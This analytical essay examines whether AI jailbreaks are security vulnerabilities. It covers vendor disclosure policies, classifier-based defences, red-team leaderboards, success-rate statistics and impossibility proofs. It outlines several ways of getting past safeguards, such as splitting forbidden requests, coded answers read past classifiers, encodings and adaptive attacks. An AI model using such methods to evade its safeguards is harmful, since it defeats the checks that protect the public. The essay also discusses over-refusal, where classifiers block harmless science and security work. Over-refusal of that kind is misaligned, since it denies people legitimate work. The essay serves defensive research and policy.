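DeepSeek's statement classed the attack as a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. Its entry in the CERT/CC note lists its status for Inception as "not affected", although the note's main text includes DeepSeek among the affected services. DeepSeek didn't deny that the technique got around its restrictions, and promised to keep improving the model's protection. It apparently took "affected" to mean affected by a vulnerability, and didn't consider a jailbreak one. CERT/CC, however, had used "vulnerable" in the note's title to describe services that could be jailbroken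 this way.

An established coordination centre has been willing to handle jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, at least in this case. The response also shows that the centre's classification has little binding force. A vendor can decline to answer, or accept the facts but reject the label.

### What developers accept as a security report

Each developer decides which reports its security team will handle. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks most clearly. It is a CVE numbering authority for its own products, and its assignment policy of 20 November 2025 covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. The policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", which include jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. OpenAI encourages people to report these through "dedicated channels".

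Oddly, OpenAI uses the word "vulnerabilities" for the problems it rules out. The group includes jailbreaks, which always involve an attacker, and hallucinations, which usually don't. All the items concern the model's behaviour or content, so OpenAI has drawn its boundary according to what goes wrong, regardless of whether an adversary is present.

A jailbreak of ChatGPT would face a second obstacle under the same policy. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for problems on its own servers, so even a conventional bug in a hosted service may not get one. It assigns them mainly for software that it distributes, including cases where users must act to resolve the problem. The exclusion may not be final, because if a problem is already public, a refusal to assign a number sends the decision to a supervising body, whether the refusal covers a single case or is a blanket one announced in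 advance.

Microsoft sorts reports by their consequences. In its current severity classification for AI systems, it rates a prompt injection "critical" if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating is "important". Microsoft assesses reports of harmful content separately, deciding whether they are in scope for investigation but not rating their severity.

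The content that Microsoft will investigate includes information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons that is not readily available to the public, and output that greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed for a harmful or unlawful activity. When deciding whether to investigate, Microsoft considers how detailed the answer is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. Critics raise some of these considerations when they deny that jailbreaks are vulnerabilities, but Microsoft uses them to sort reports after accepting that some deserve investigation.

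Anthropic has a programme dedicated to cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Researchers can submit possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. Techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt are out of scope, because Anthropic doesn't consider them cybersecurity risks and publishes the prompts itself.

Anthropic also distinguishes between what its classifiers block and what it is worried about. It sorts cyber requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses, low-risk dual uses and benign uses. Its classifiers block many low-risk dual-use requests, and some benign ones, to leave a margin of safety. Someone who gets a low-risk request through has bypassed a safeguard, but Anthropic doesn't regard that category as highly concerning. A tester who reports only that a request got past the classifier therefore hasn't shown that the result is serious.

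The best overview of the remaining developers is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), which is the basis for the entries below on Google, Meta, xAI and CBRN programmes. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the training programme MATS who has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. They are campaigning for better ways to report jailbreaks, so they have a stake in the subject.

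| Developer | Treatment of jailbreaks | Separate channel | Stated reason or dividing line | According to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Out of scope for CVE numbers | "Dedicated channels" for safety issues; a bounty programme for CBRN jailbreaks | The CVE policy is for threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems, software and data | OpenAI; Barton-Cooper and Gleave for the bounty |
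| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 in scope for a dedicated programme; system prompt disclosure out of scope | The cyber programme on HackerOne; a different programme for CBRN jailbreaks | Disclosing a system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk | Anthropic; Barton-Cooper and Gleave for CBRN |
| Google | Out of scope for vulnerability disclosure | Feedback and legal forms inside the product | Fixes need long-term work across several disciplines | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
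| Microsoft | Prompt injection with a security impact in scope and rated; harmful content in or out of scope, unrated | Separate assessment of content reports | Security impact determines severity; for content, the detail and public availability of the answer matter | Microsoft |
| Meta | Out of scope for vulnerability disclosure | None named | The programme concentrates on traditional security faults | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
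| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Out of scope for the bounty programme | An email address for safety reports | "Model issues" do not belong in the programme | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

The reasons in the table differ in kind. OpenAI's amounts to the narrow reading of a security policy, in which security means protecting systems and data. Google says jailbreaks are hard to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if Google is right, the difficulty of fixing something doesn't determine whether it is a vulnerability, though it could be a sensible reason to send reports to a different team.

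Separate channels for reporting jailbreaks also differ widely in what they accept. Anthropic's cyber programme accepts descriptions of a technique. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product options, they found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither lets a researcher describe a method rather than a particular bad answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that it produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One unanswered report doesn't establish how xAI treats others, but it shows that a written policy of accepting reports through a separate channel doesn't guarantee that anyone will assess them.

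Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. That seems a little too strong, because Microsoft welcomes reports about safety and societal harm in its classification and lists harmful content that it may investigate. The classification has no "jailbreak" category, so a researcher would have to present the finding as a content problem.

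The rules for jailbreaks can also vary within a company. Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks differently from CBRN ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure, since the cyber programme followed the government's intervention over Fable 5. If they are right, the difference is due more to recent events than to any view of what jailbreaks are.

### Microsoft's position on severity

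Microsoft's 2024 post also contains the most explicit statement by a large developer about how to rate the severity of jailbreaks. "As a technique," Microsoft wrote, "jailbreaks should not have an incident severity of their own". Microsoft said severity should depend on the consequences of the whole event. A jailbreak that produces harmful content only one user sees causes limited harm. The incident is more severe if the jailbreak makes the system take automated actions or produce content that other people will see.

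Later that month, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich applied the same reasoning to a new jailbreak called Skeleton Key. Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) quotes him as saying that jailbreaks narrow the gap between what a model can do, given the user's credentials, and what it is willing to do. An attack on the model doesn't by itself give the attacker access to another user's data or control of the system. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* ranks indirect attacks as the greater risk because they can give outsiders access to privileged information.

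Microsoft's current rules still follow this position, rating prompt injection by its security impact and giving the technique no rating of its own. The 2024 post implied that harmful content shown to one user would be at the lower end of a scale, but the current rules don't put content on a scale at all. Microsoft presents this as its approach "at this stage", so it may change.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Microsoft was also among the companies, with Amazon and Google, that collaborated on Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. That scale takes a contrasting approach by grading the technique itself, partly by how many different tasks it works on and how easily an attacker could find it. Under both approaches, a jailbreak matters because of what it makes possible, but they differ on whether anyone can judge this before an incident occurs.

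Conventional security routinely gives software bugs CVSS scores before anyone has exploited them. Microsoft's phrase "incident severity" refers to something that has already happened. Its rule of classifying by content is sensible for incidents, because the same technique might produce an insult in one conversation and a weapons recipe in another, and the second deserves a faster response. The rule works less well for a researcher's report. A researcher who has found a universal jailbreak may demonstrate it with a harmless example to avoid producing anything dangerous. If Microsoft classifies the report by the content of that example, it could treat the report as out of scope and leave the technique available to people who would use it for something worse.

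## Can a jailbreak be patched?

The patch for the file server was a single check that applied to every request, including requests for file names nobody had thought of yet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers can usually stop a reported jailbreak too. It is much harder for developers to tell what else the fix has stopped.

A model learns in training which requests to refuse. Developers can change this behavior only indirectly, by collecting examples and adjusting the model's parameters until it handles those examples correctly. They can test the result on other samples, but there are far too many ways to phrase a request to test them all. An adjustment that blocks one jailbreak may also enable another, or make the model refuse requests it used to answer.

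The software around a model can have ordinary bugs. An outside tester of an early set of Anthropic's classifiers appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) traced the result to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens of an answer after a classifier had flagged it. An engineer can patch an error like that in the usual sense.

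### What developers change

A developer can train a model to refuse a reported attack by adding examples of it to the training data, each paired with a refusal. This can stop that attack and similar ones. But the model still has the knowledge the attacker wanted, and a technique unlike the examples may still extract it. Even methods designed to resist attacks in general have failed quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers publicly broke one of the best training methods of its time within hours of its release.

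A text filter is quicker to set up. It blocks messages that contain particular words or patterns, so it can stop a prompt that people are copying from a public forum, but not a reworded version. When FAR.AI's researchers built the attacks for their leaderboard, they expected developers to have already blocked widely shared prompts, so they kept the idea behind each prompt and reworded it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) states that the underlying mechanism still works after the exact wording stops working.

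A classifier trained on examples of the attack can recognise rewordings of it, because it learns what such attacks have in common. The classifier is also separate from the model, so the developer can update it without affecting the model's other behaviour. Anthropic's fix for the reported Fable 5 jailbreak was a classifier. However, a classifier also misses some attacks, and the model behind it is no more likely to refuse those than before.

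Banning an account removes one attacker, but anyone else who knows the jailbreak can still use it, and the banned user may come back under another name. Bans, filters and external classifiers also depend on the developer running the model, so they offer little protection once anyone can download it.

### Blocking a technique from one example

In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed that developers should put less effort into building a model that resists every jailbreak and more into responding quickly to new ones. They tested the idea with six known attack techniques on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A classifier in front of each model checked the user's input.

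The researchers gave each defence a few successful examples of each jailbreak technique. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per technique, aimed at a range of harmful requests, and the defences learned from these imitations and from harmless messages. One defence generated text-matching patterns, and another retrained the input classifier. A third compared new prompts with known attacks, a fourth showed the classifier similar examples, and the fifth added protective text to the user's message. The researchers tested all five on new attacks that used the same techniques and on unseen variants, such as the same technique with a different encoding.

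Retraining the classifier worked best. After one example of each technique, attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and unseen variants less than 1/15 as often. Text patterns also did well on the original techniques but lost more of their effect on the variants. Generating more imitations helped a lot, while using a more capable model to write them helped modestly.

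A fifteenfold reduction can still leave a usable attack. A variant that had worked half the time would now work about one time in thirty, and a patient attacker could keep trying. The study's design also favoured the defender, because the researchers chose the variants in advance and nobody examined the updated classifier for ways around it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, but a developer who never notices an attack has no example to learn from.

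### Two generations of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers largely on invented attacks, so it doesn't have to wait for real ones. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes requests and answers of both kinds. The developers translate and paraphrase this material, disguise it using known jailbreaking techniques, and have a model invent further attacks.

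They use the results to train one classifier for inputs and one for outputs. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless answers.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. This early version refused far more requests than later ones.

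A second version, covering only chemical weapons, had a more practical refusal rate. In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that the developers had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without them. It refused an extra 0.38% of real user traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power. No single version had both the best result against human attackers and an acceptable refusal rate.

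A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described two kinds of attack that beat this design. In one, the attacker split a forbidden request into pieces, scattered them through harmless-looking text and had the model reassemble them. In the other, the model answered in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier with no access to the question. Such attacks can make the model's answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. This difference suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

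More training examples could not have fully solved the problem of coded answers, because the output classifier did not receive the question, which contained the key to the code. Anthropic instead built an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This made the safeguards use about 50% more compute, so the developers added a first stage that needs less compute, screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones.

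In the latest version, the first stage is a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations rather than its text. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses their combined score (0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier) to decide whether to block.

Anthropic paid people to red-team each version, or attack it to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers tried to get answers to eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answers.

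| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | High-risk attacks per thousand attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost compared with the original design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
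| Probe plus exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The newer systems clearly need less computing power, but testers found too few high-risk attacks to rank them with confidence. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four such attacks, and the testers found one. Anthropic also changed the guarded model, the questions and the rewards between some rounds. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage exchange classifier, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

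### Attackers who study the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each defence, they chose an attack method that seemed likely to beat it. In some of these methods, a language model writes prompts, then improves them using scores for how close each came to working. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

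The original evaluations had mostly used fixed sets of old attacks, or general-purpose attack software that nobody had adapted to the defence. A developer can make a system block the attacks in a fixed set without making it much harder to attack in other ways.

RPO, one of the twelve defences, adds a protective text to the prompt. Its designers optimised this text against known attacks, but adapted attacks beat it 96% or 98% of the time, depending on the method. Two defences against prompt injection also change the prompt. They let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95% of adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with these prompting defences and the types that worked without them.

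The researchers tested each defence on its own against an attacker with plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether the defence could withstand the attack, not how much effort the attack would take. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, judges the classifiers by how much effort a jailbreak takes, because enough effort "deters a lot of people". Sharma doesn't call them bulletproof. By that standard, a developer can count a fix as successful while a way through still exists. A fix to the file server would not count as successful if a guest could still leave the public folder after 30 hours of trying.

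### What the FAR.AI leaderboard found

Timm and colleagues tested how well developers had dealt with attacks that were already public. They collected 67 building blocks, such as fictional framings and encodings, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer combined them into 500 more. The attacks targeted five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The researchers first tried each attack on eight harmful requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and then on the full set of 72, where FAR.AI applied its three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak.

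In July 2026, Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert's 500. Gemini 3.1 Pro was vulnerable to 18 of the random attacks and 231 of the expert's. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or on their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The expert's combinations mostly exploited the same weak points as the random ones, but more effectively.

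An update can make a model less vulnerable to universal jailbreaks in one domain but not in others. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. The developer may have focused on biology, but the test can't show what the developer changed.

The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that developers can defend against a large set of known techniques. They are weaker evidence that developers can stop determined attackers, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust a prompt based on the model's responses. Less than a week after FAR.AI published the leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The counts for Grok and Gemini may also be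 too low, because the automated graders missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks in a check against human judgements.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Jailbreaks still sometimes work on newer models. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the rate was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The rates were 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest that Gray Swan held later in November, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

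Even if each attempt has a low success rate, the chance of at least one success can be high over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1.4%, 100 attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%, and about 50 attempts give an even chance.

Real attempts are not independent, though. Suppose that one technique in fifty works 70% of the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is still 1.4%, but an attacker who picks one technique at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 2% chance of success, because that technique probably never works. Picking at random again before each attempt raises the chance to 76%. A skilled attacker may do better still by learning from each failure, and anyone who finds a technique that works can reuse it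 or share it.

Red-teamers in Gray Swan's contest made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. If every attempt had independently had a 2.8% chance of success, someone making 100 attempts would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 ever succeeded. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but success was probably concentrated among people who knew or found effective techniques.

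Monitoring and bans can cut an attack short. Suppose, for simplicity, that attempts are independent, that each has a 1.4% chance of success, and that each failure carries a 5% chance of a ban. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is then 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.986 × 0.05), or about 22%, even with no other limit on attempts. With six accounts, the chance rises to about 78%. Bans therefore help most when new accounts are hard to get and the developer can link them to the same person. Monitoring also helps after a successful attack, because it can give the developer the example needed to retrain a classifier before many people use the technique.

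A single success in these tests usually achieves much less than a universal jailbreak. Someone trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, and a technique that worked once might fail on the next question.

### The cost in harmless requests

A developer could stop every jailbreak by refusing every request. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, accounts for this in the safety index it introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on similar subjects, and gives more weight to refusals. One of its five tests checks whether refusals hold under common jailbreaking techniques. The company tests open-weight models without external classifiers, since an attacker running such a model could leave them out.

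Fixing particular jailbreaks can also make models refuse more harmless requests. All five defences that Peng and colleagues tested had this effect, although retraining the classifier added very few refusals. The change in Anthropic's figures is encouraging. On a service with ten million requests a day, an extra 0.38% would mean 38,000 more refusals, while the newest system's total of 0.05% would mean 5,000. Some of those refusals would be justified.

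An average across all users can hide greater harm to people whose work is close to the boundary of what models allow. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Communications of the ACM gives the example of physics students whose questions about nuclear topics get blocked. Bianco (2026) warns in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models can delay security defenders responding to an attack in progress, while the attackers work without the same restrictions. A developer who widens a cyber classifier to catch one more jailbreak may therefore stop defenders from using the model to repair the damage from an attack.

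### How long a fix takes

Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because, it says, fixes need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can block a whole class of jailbreaks. Experiments by Peng and colleagues in 2024 support that reply when the developer already has a classifier to retrain and the new attacks resemble the examples. Jailbreaks can also go unfixed for reasons other than technical difficulty. In May 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Testing the new model against known public attacks could have caught it.

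Google has a better case about building the safeguards in the first place. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results on their leaderboard to more than a year of work on layered defences. A few examples are also sometimes not enough, as Anthropic found when coded answers exposed a limit in the design of its classifiers.

A developer working on long-term safeguards should still accept jailbreak reports. Even with a good classifier, it needs examples of the attacks that get through, and outside researchers can provide some. If the developer can't block a technique quickly, an early report gives it more time to redesign the safeguard, watch for people using the technique and restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities.

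## Are jailbreaks a permanent class of weakness, like Spectre or injection?

Developers can usually block a particular jailbreak, but nobody has yet shown that a capable chat model has none left. Many people conclude that jailbreaks follow from how language models work and will last as long as that design does. Jailbreaks are closer to Spectre than to SQL injection. Spectre lets attackers steal data by exploiting a processor's shortcuts, and processor makers have reduced it without removing it, while SQL injection has a complete fix that any programmer can apply. Still, the mathematical proofs cited to show that jailbreaks are permanent establish less than is often claimed.

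### Spectre and the price of speed

A processor often has to wait for data from memory before it can tell which instruction comes next. To save time, it predicts the next instruction from what happened before and carries on, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back. According to *Spectre Attacks* (2018), people had assumed that these discarded steps had no security implications.

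However, data that the processor fetched during the discarded steps stays in its cache, a small, fast memory. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) explains how this leaks secrets. Suppose a program checks that nobody reads past the end of a list. An attacker sends it many valid requests, so the processor starts to predict that the check will pass. The attacker then sends an invalid request. Before the check finishes, the processor reads a secret value from past the end of the list and uses it to choose which piece of memory to load next. The attacker times how long each piece takes to load and works out the secret from the fastest one, which was already in the cache.

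Spectre vulnerabilities arise without any single component malfunctioning. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) calls them "fundamental design flaws" rather than processor bugs, and adds that top experts overlooked them for decades. Intel, AMD, ARM and IBM all reported affected products. The researchers, who worked at Google, knew of no comprehensive fix in software. Google's Chrome therefore stopped relying on programming language rules to keep secrets apart, and put code from different sources into separate processes, each with its own memory.

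The defences slowed some tasks more than others. Behrens found that they slowed a test of the Linux operating system by more than 30% on older processors but by less than 3% on newer ones, mainly because the newer chips no longer needed the defences that caused the most slowdown. In a test of JavaScript in the Firefox browser, the slowdown stayed at about 20%, because even the latest processors were still vulnerable to the relevant attacks.

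### How programmers fixed SQL injection

SQL injection is possible when a programmer builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor has typed into a form. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command with gaps and passes the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database treats that text only as data, so nothing in it can change the command. David C of the NCSC writes that SQL injection attacks, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

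A class of weakness can stay in the CWE catalogue permanently even though no particular product has to contain it. SQL injection is still listed, and a programmer could introduce a new case tomorrow, but the owner of one website can remove it from the site's code. Resilient Cyber compares jailbreaks to SQL injection as a category that the industry learned it could not always eliminate. The comparison holds for the industry as a whole but not for individual products, because no developer knows how to remove jailbreaks from a chat model.

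### What carries over from the NCSC's argument

In December 2025, David C argued that prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query, because a language model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data. Developers can mark some text as data, or train a model to prioritise their instructions, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.

In the post, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but David C doubts that they can fix this one, and suggests that language models may be the wrong tool for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

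That argument concerns instructions from third parties, and its central point applies less well to jailbreaks. If a model perfectly separated instructions from data, a hidden command in a job applicant's CV would have no effect on it. But a chatbot's user is supposed to give it instructions, so most jailbreaks would still arrive through the channel meant for instructions. The model would have to judge from the meaning of each request whether to refuse, so jailbreaks could outlast prompt injection.

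The recommended defence is also harder to apply to jailbreaks. David C favours a simple rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model reading email from strangers would then lose access to sensitive tools. In many jailbreaks, however, the attacker wants knowledge or skill already in the model's parameters, which the developer can't remove for one conversation. The nearest equivalent is to offer different versions to different people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a small number of trusted partners could use at first. Fable 5 still contains the abilities that its safeguards restrict.

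The rest of the NCSC's advice also suits jailbreaks well. Buyers should distrust any product that promises to stop all attacks, and defenders can get early warning from failed attempts, because attackers usually have to refine their attacks before one works.

### Why jailbreaks are closer to Spectre

Spectre and jailbreaks both exploit something that makes the product valuable. Processors are fast partly because they execute instructions speculatively, and chat models are useful because they contain a lot of knowledge and can follow unfamiliar instructions. Competing companies use the same general designs, so each problem affects a whole industry.

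Makers could eliminate either weakness by giving up most of the benefit of the design that causes it. A processor that never executed instructions speculatively would be immune to Spectre, but slower. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar option for language models, allowing only inputs and outputs that the developer has approved in advance. No unexpected answer could then reach a user, but the model would lose much of its usefulness.

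Less drastic defences also have drawbacks. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique behind the government's intervention over Fable 5 in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. As with Spectre, engineering can reduce some of the overhead. Anthropic's newest published classifier design needs only a small fraction of the computing power of the original.

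Jailbreaks are harder to rule out than Spectre because nobody has an exact definition of a request that would help someone build a weapon. Spectre breaks a rule that an engineer can state exactly: one program must not learn what is in another's memory. Mcilroy and colleagues could therefore describe a simplified processor mathematically and prove that a particular defence worked on it. Individual jailbreaks are quicker to deal with, however. Anthropic had its new classifier within about two weeks, while a flawed processor can stay in use for years.

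### A proof about rare behaviour

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that jailbreaks will always exist. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. Training can make α tiny, but each sentence of a prompt changes the weights. A sentence much more typical of the bad source makes the model more likely to continue as that source would.

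The theorem depends on two main assumptions. The first is that each sentence drawn from the bad source provides, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence, β, that the text comes from that source and not the good one. The second is that the bad source's average behaviour score, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), never rises above some negative number, γ, whatever the prompt.

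Under these assumptions, for any small margin ε, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4),

using natural logarithms. In plain terms, if training makes a behaviour rare but not impossible, some prompt will bring it back.

The logarithm makes this result more worrying, because making the bad source much rarer lengthens the required prompt only slightly. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of about five sentences. Training that made the bad source a thousand times rarer would add fewer than two sentences. These values of α and β are within the ranges the researchers estimated for Meta's Llama models.

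Wolf and colleagues also tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, a small chat model. They trained a copy to behave badly in one respect, such as being disagreeable, and used sentences from the copy as prompts for the original. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, roughly as predicted. A protective text at the start of the prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. β was about five times higher for the chat model than for a version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

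The copy was only a stand-in, since nobody can extract a "bad source" from a real model. The theorem also doesn't apply if training has removed a behaviour completely (α = 0). It covers only the model itself, and a separate input classifier might recognise and block several sentences of obviously bad text. Bad behaviour is also different from dangerous ability, since a model can become hostile, or willing to discuss weapons, without giving anyone a recipe that works.

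### Proofs about filters

Other proofs deal with filters. In one, Glukhov and colleagues use Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly judge the behaviour of every possible program from its code. A filter therefore can't recognise every malicious program that a user might submit or request. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

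Their second argument does apply to answers of limited length. Suppose a model can encode its answer in any way the user specifies, and the filter checks only the encoded answer. Any harmless-looking text could then be a forbidden answer in disguise, so the filter has to allow everything or nothing. The weak point is the assumption that the filter checks only the answer. Anthropic's exchange classifier also checks the conversation, which may contain the encoding instructions.

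*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter can't tell a prompt with harmful instructions sealed in a time-lock puzzle from an innocent prompt if the model can open the puzzle but the filter can't. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic method of sealing a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter lets most innocent prompts through.

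The filters in the set-up are realistic, since developers do use filters that need far less computing power than the model. The model is less realistic, because the researchers designed it to solve the puzzles and follow the instructions inside. They accept that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before they caused real damage. Their example is a 2016 attack on contracts on the Ethereum network, in which thieves took more than $60 million.

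The proof shows that prompt filters can't protect every possible model, but it leaves open whether they can protect a particular one. It also assumes that the filter can't look inside the model, so it doesn't rule out Anthropic's probe, which can. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety needs more than filters outside the model.

### The argument from incompleteness

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Resilient Cyber took the proof as mathematical confirmation that jailbreaks are permanent. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts the incompleteness theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules will always leave some true statements unproved.

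Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of the theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs. The argument uses the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always pad one with harmless text. The statement must therefore be true of some of them.

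A program could search through all possible proofs until it finds one for a statement of this kind, then print the prompt in question. This program can be much shorter than *n*, because writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits. If the search succeeded, a short program would print a prompt that no short program can print, which is a contradiction. The search therefore can never succeed, and there are true statements about forbidden prompts that no checker can verify.

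But those statements are about how short a program can be, while a safeguard has to determine whether a prompt asks for something forbidden. The proof doesn't show that any forbidden prompt gets past a safeguard. Vassilev defines forbidden prompts as those that the policy classes as unacceptable and blocks, and the search program has to go through all of them up to a given length. As written, the argument therefore depends on a way to identify forbidden prompts, which is what a perfect filter would need. Also, a filter that blocked every prompt would stop every jailbreak, even though it couldn't verify any statement about program length.

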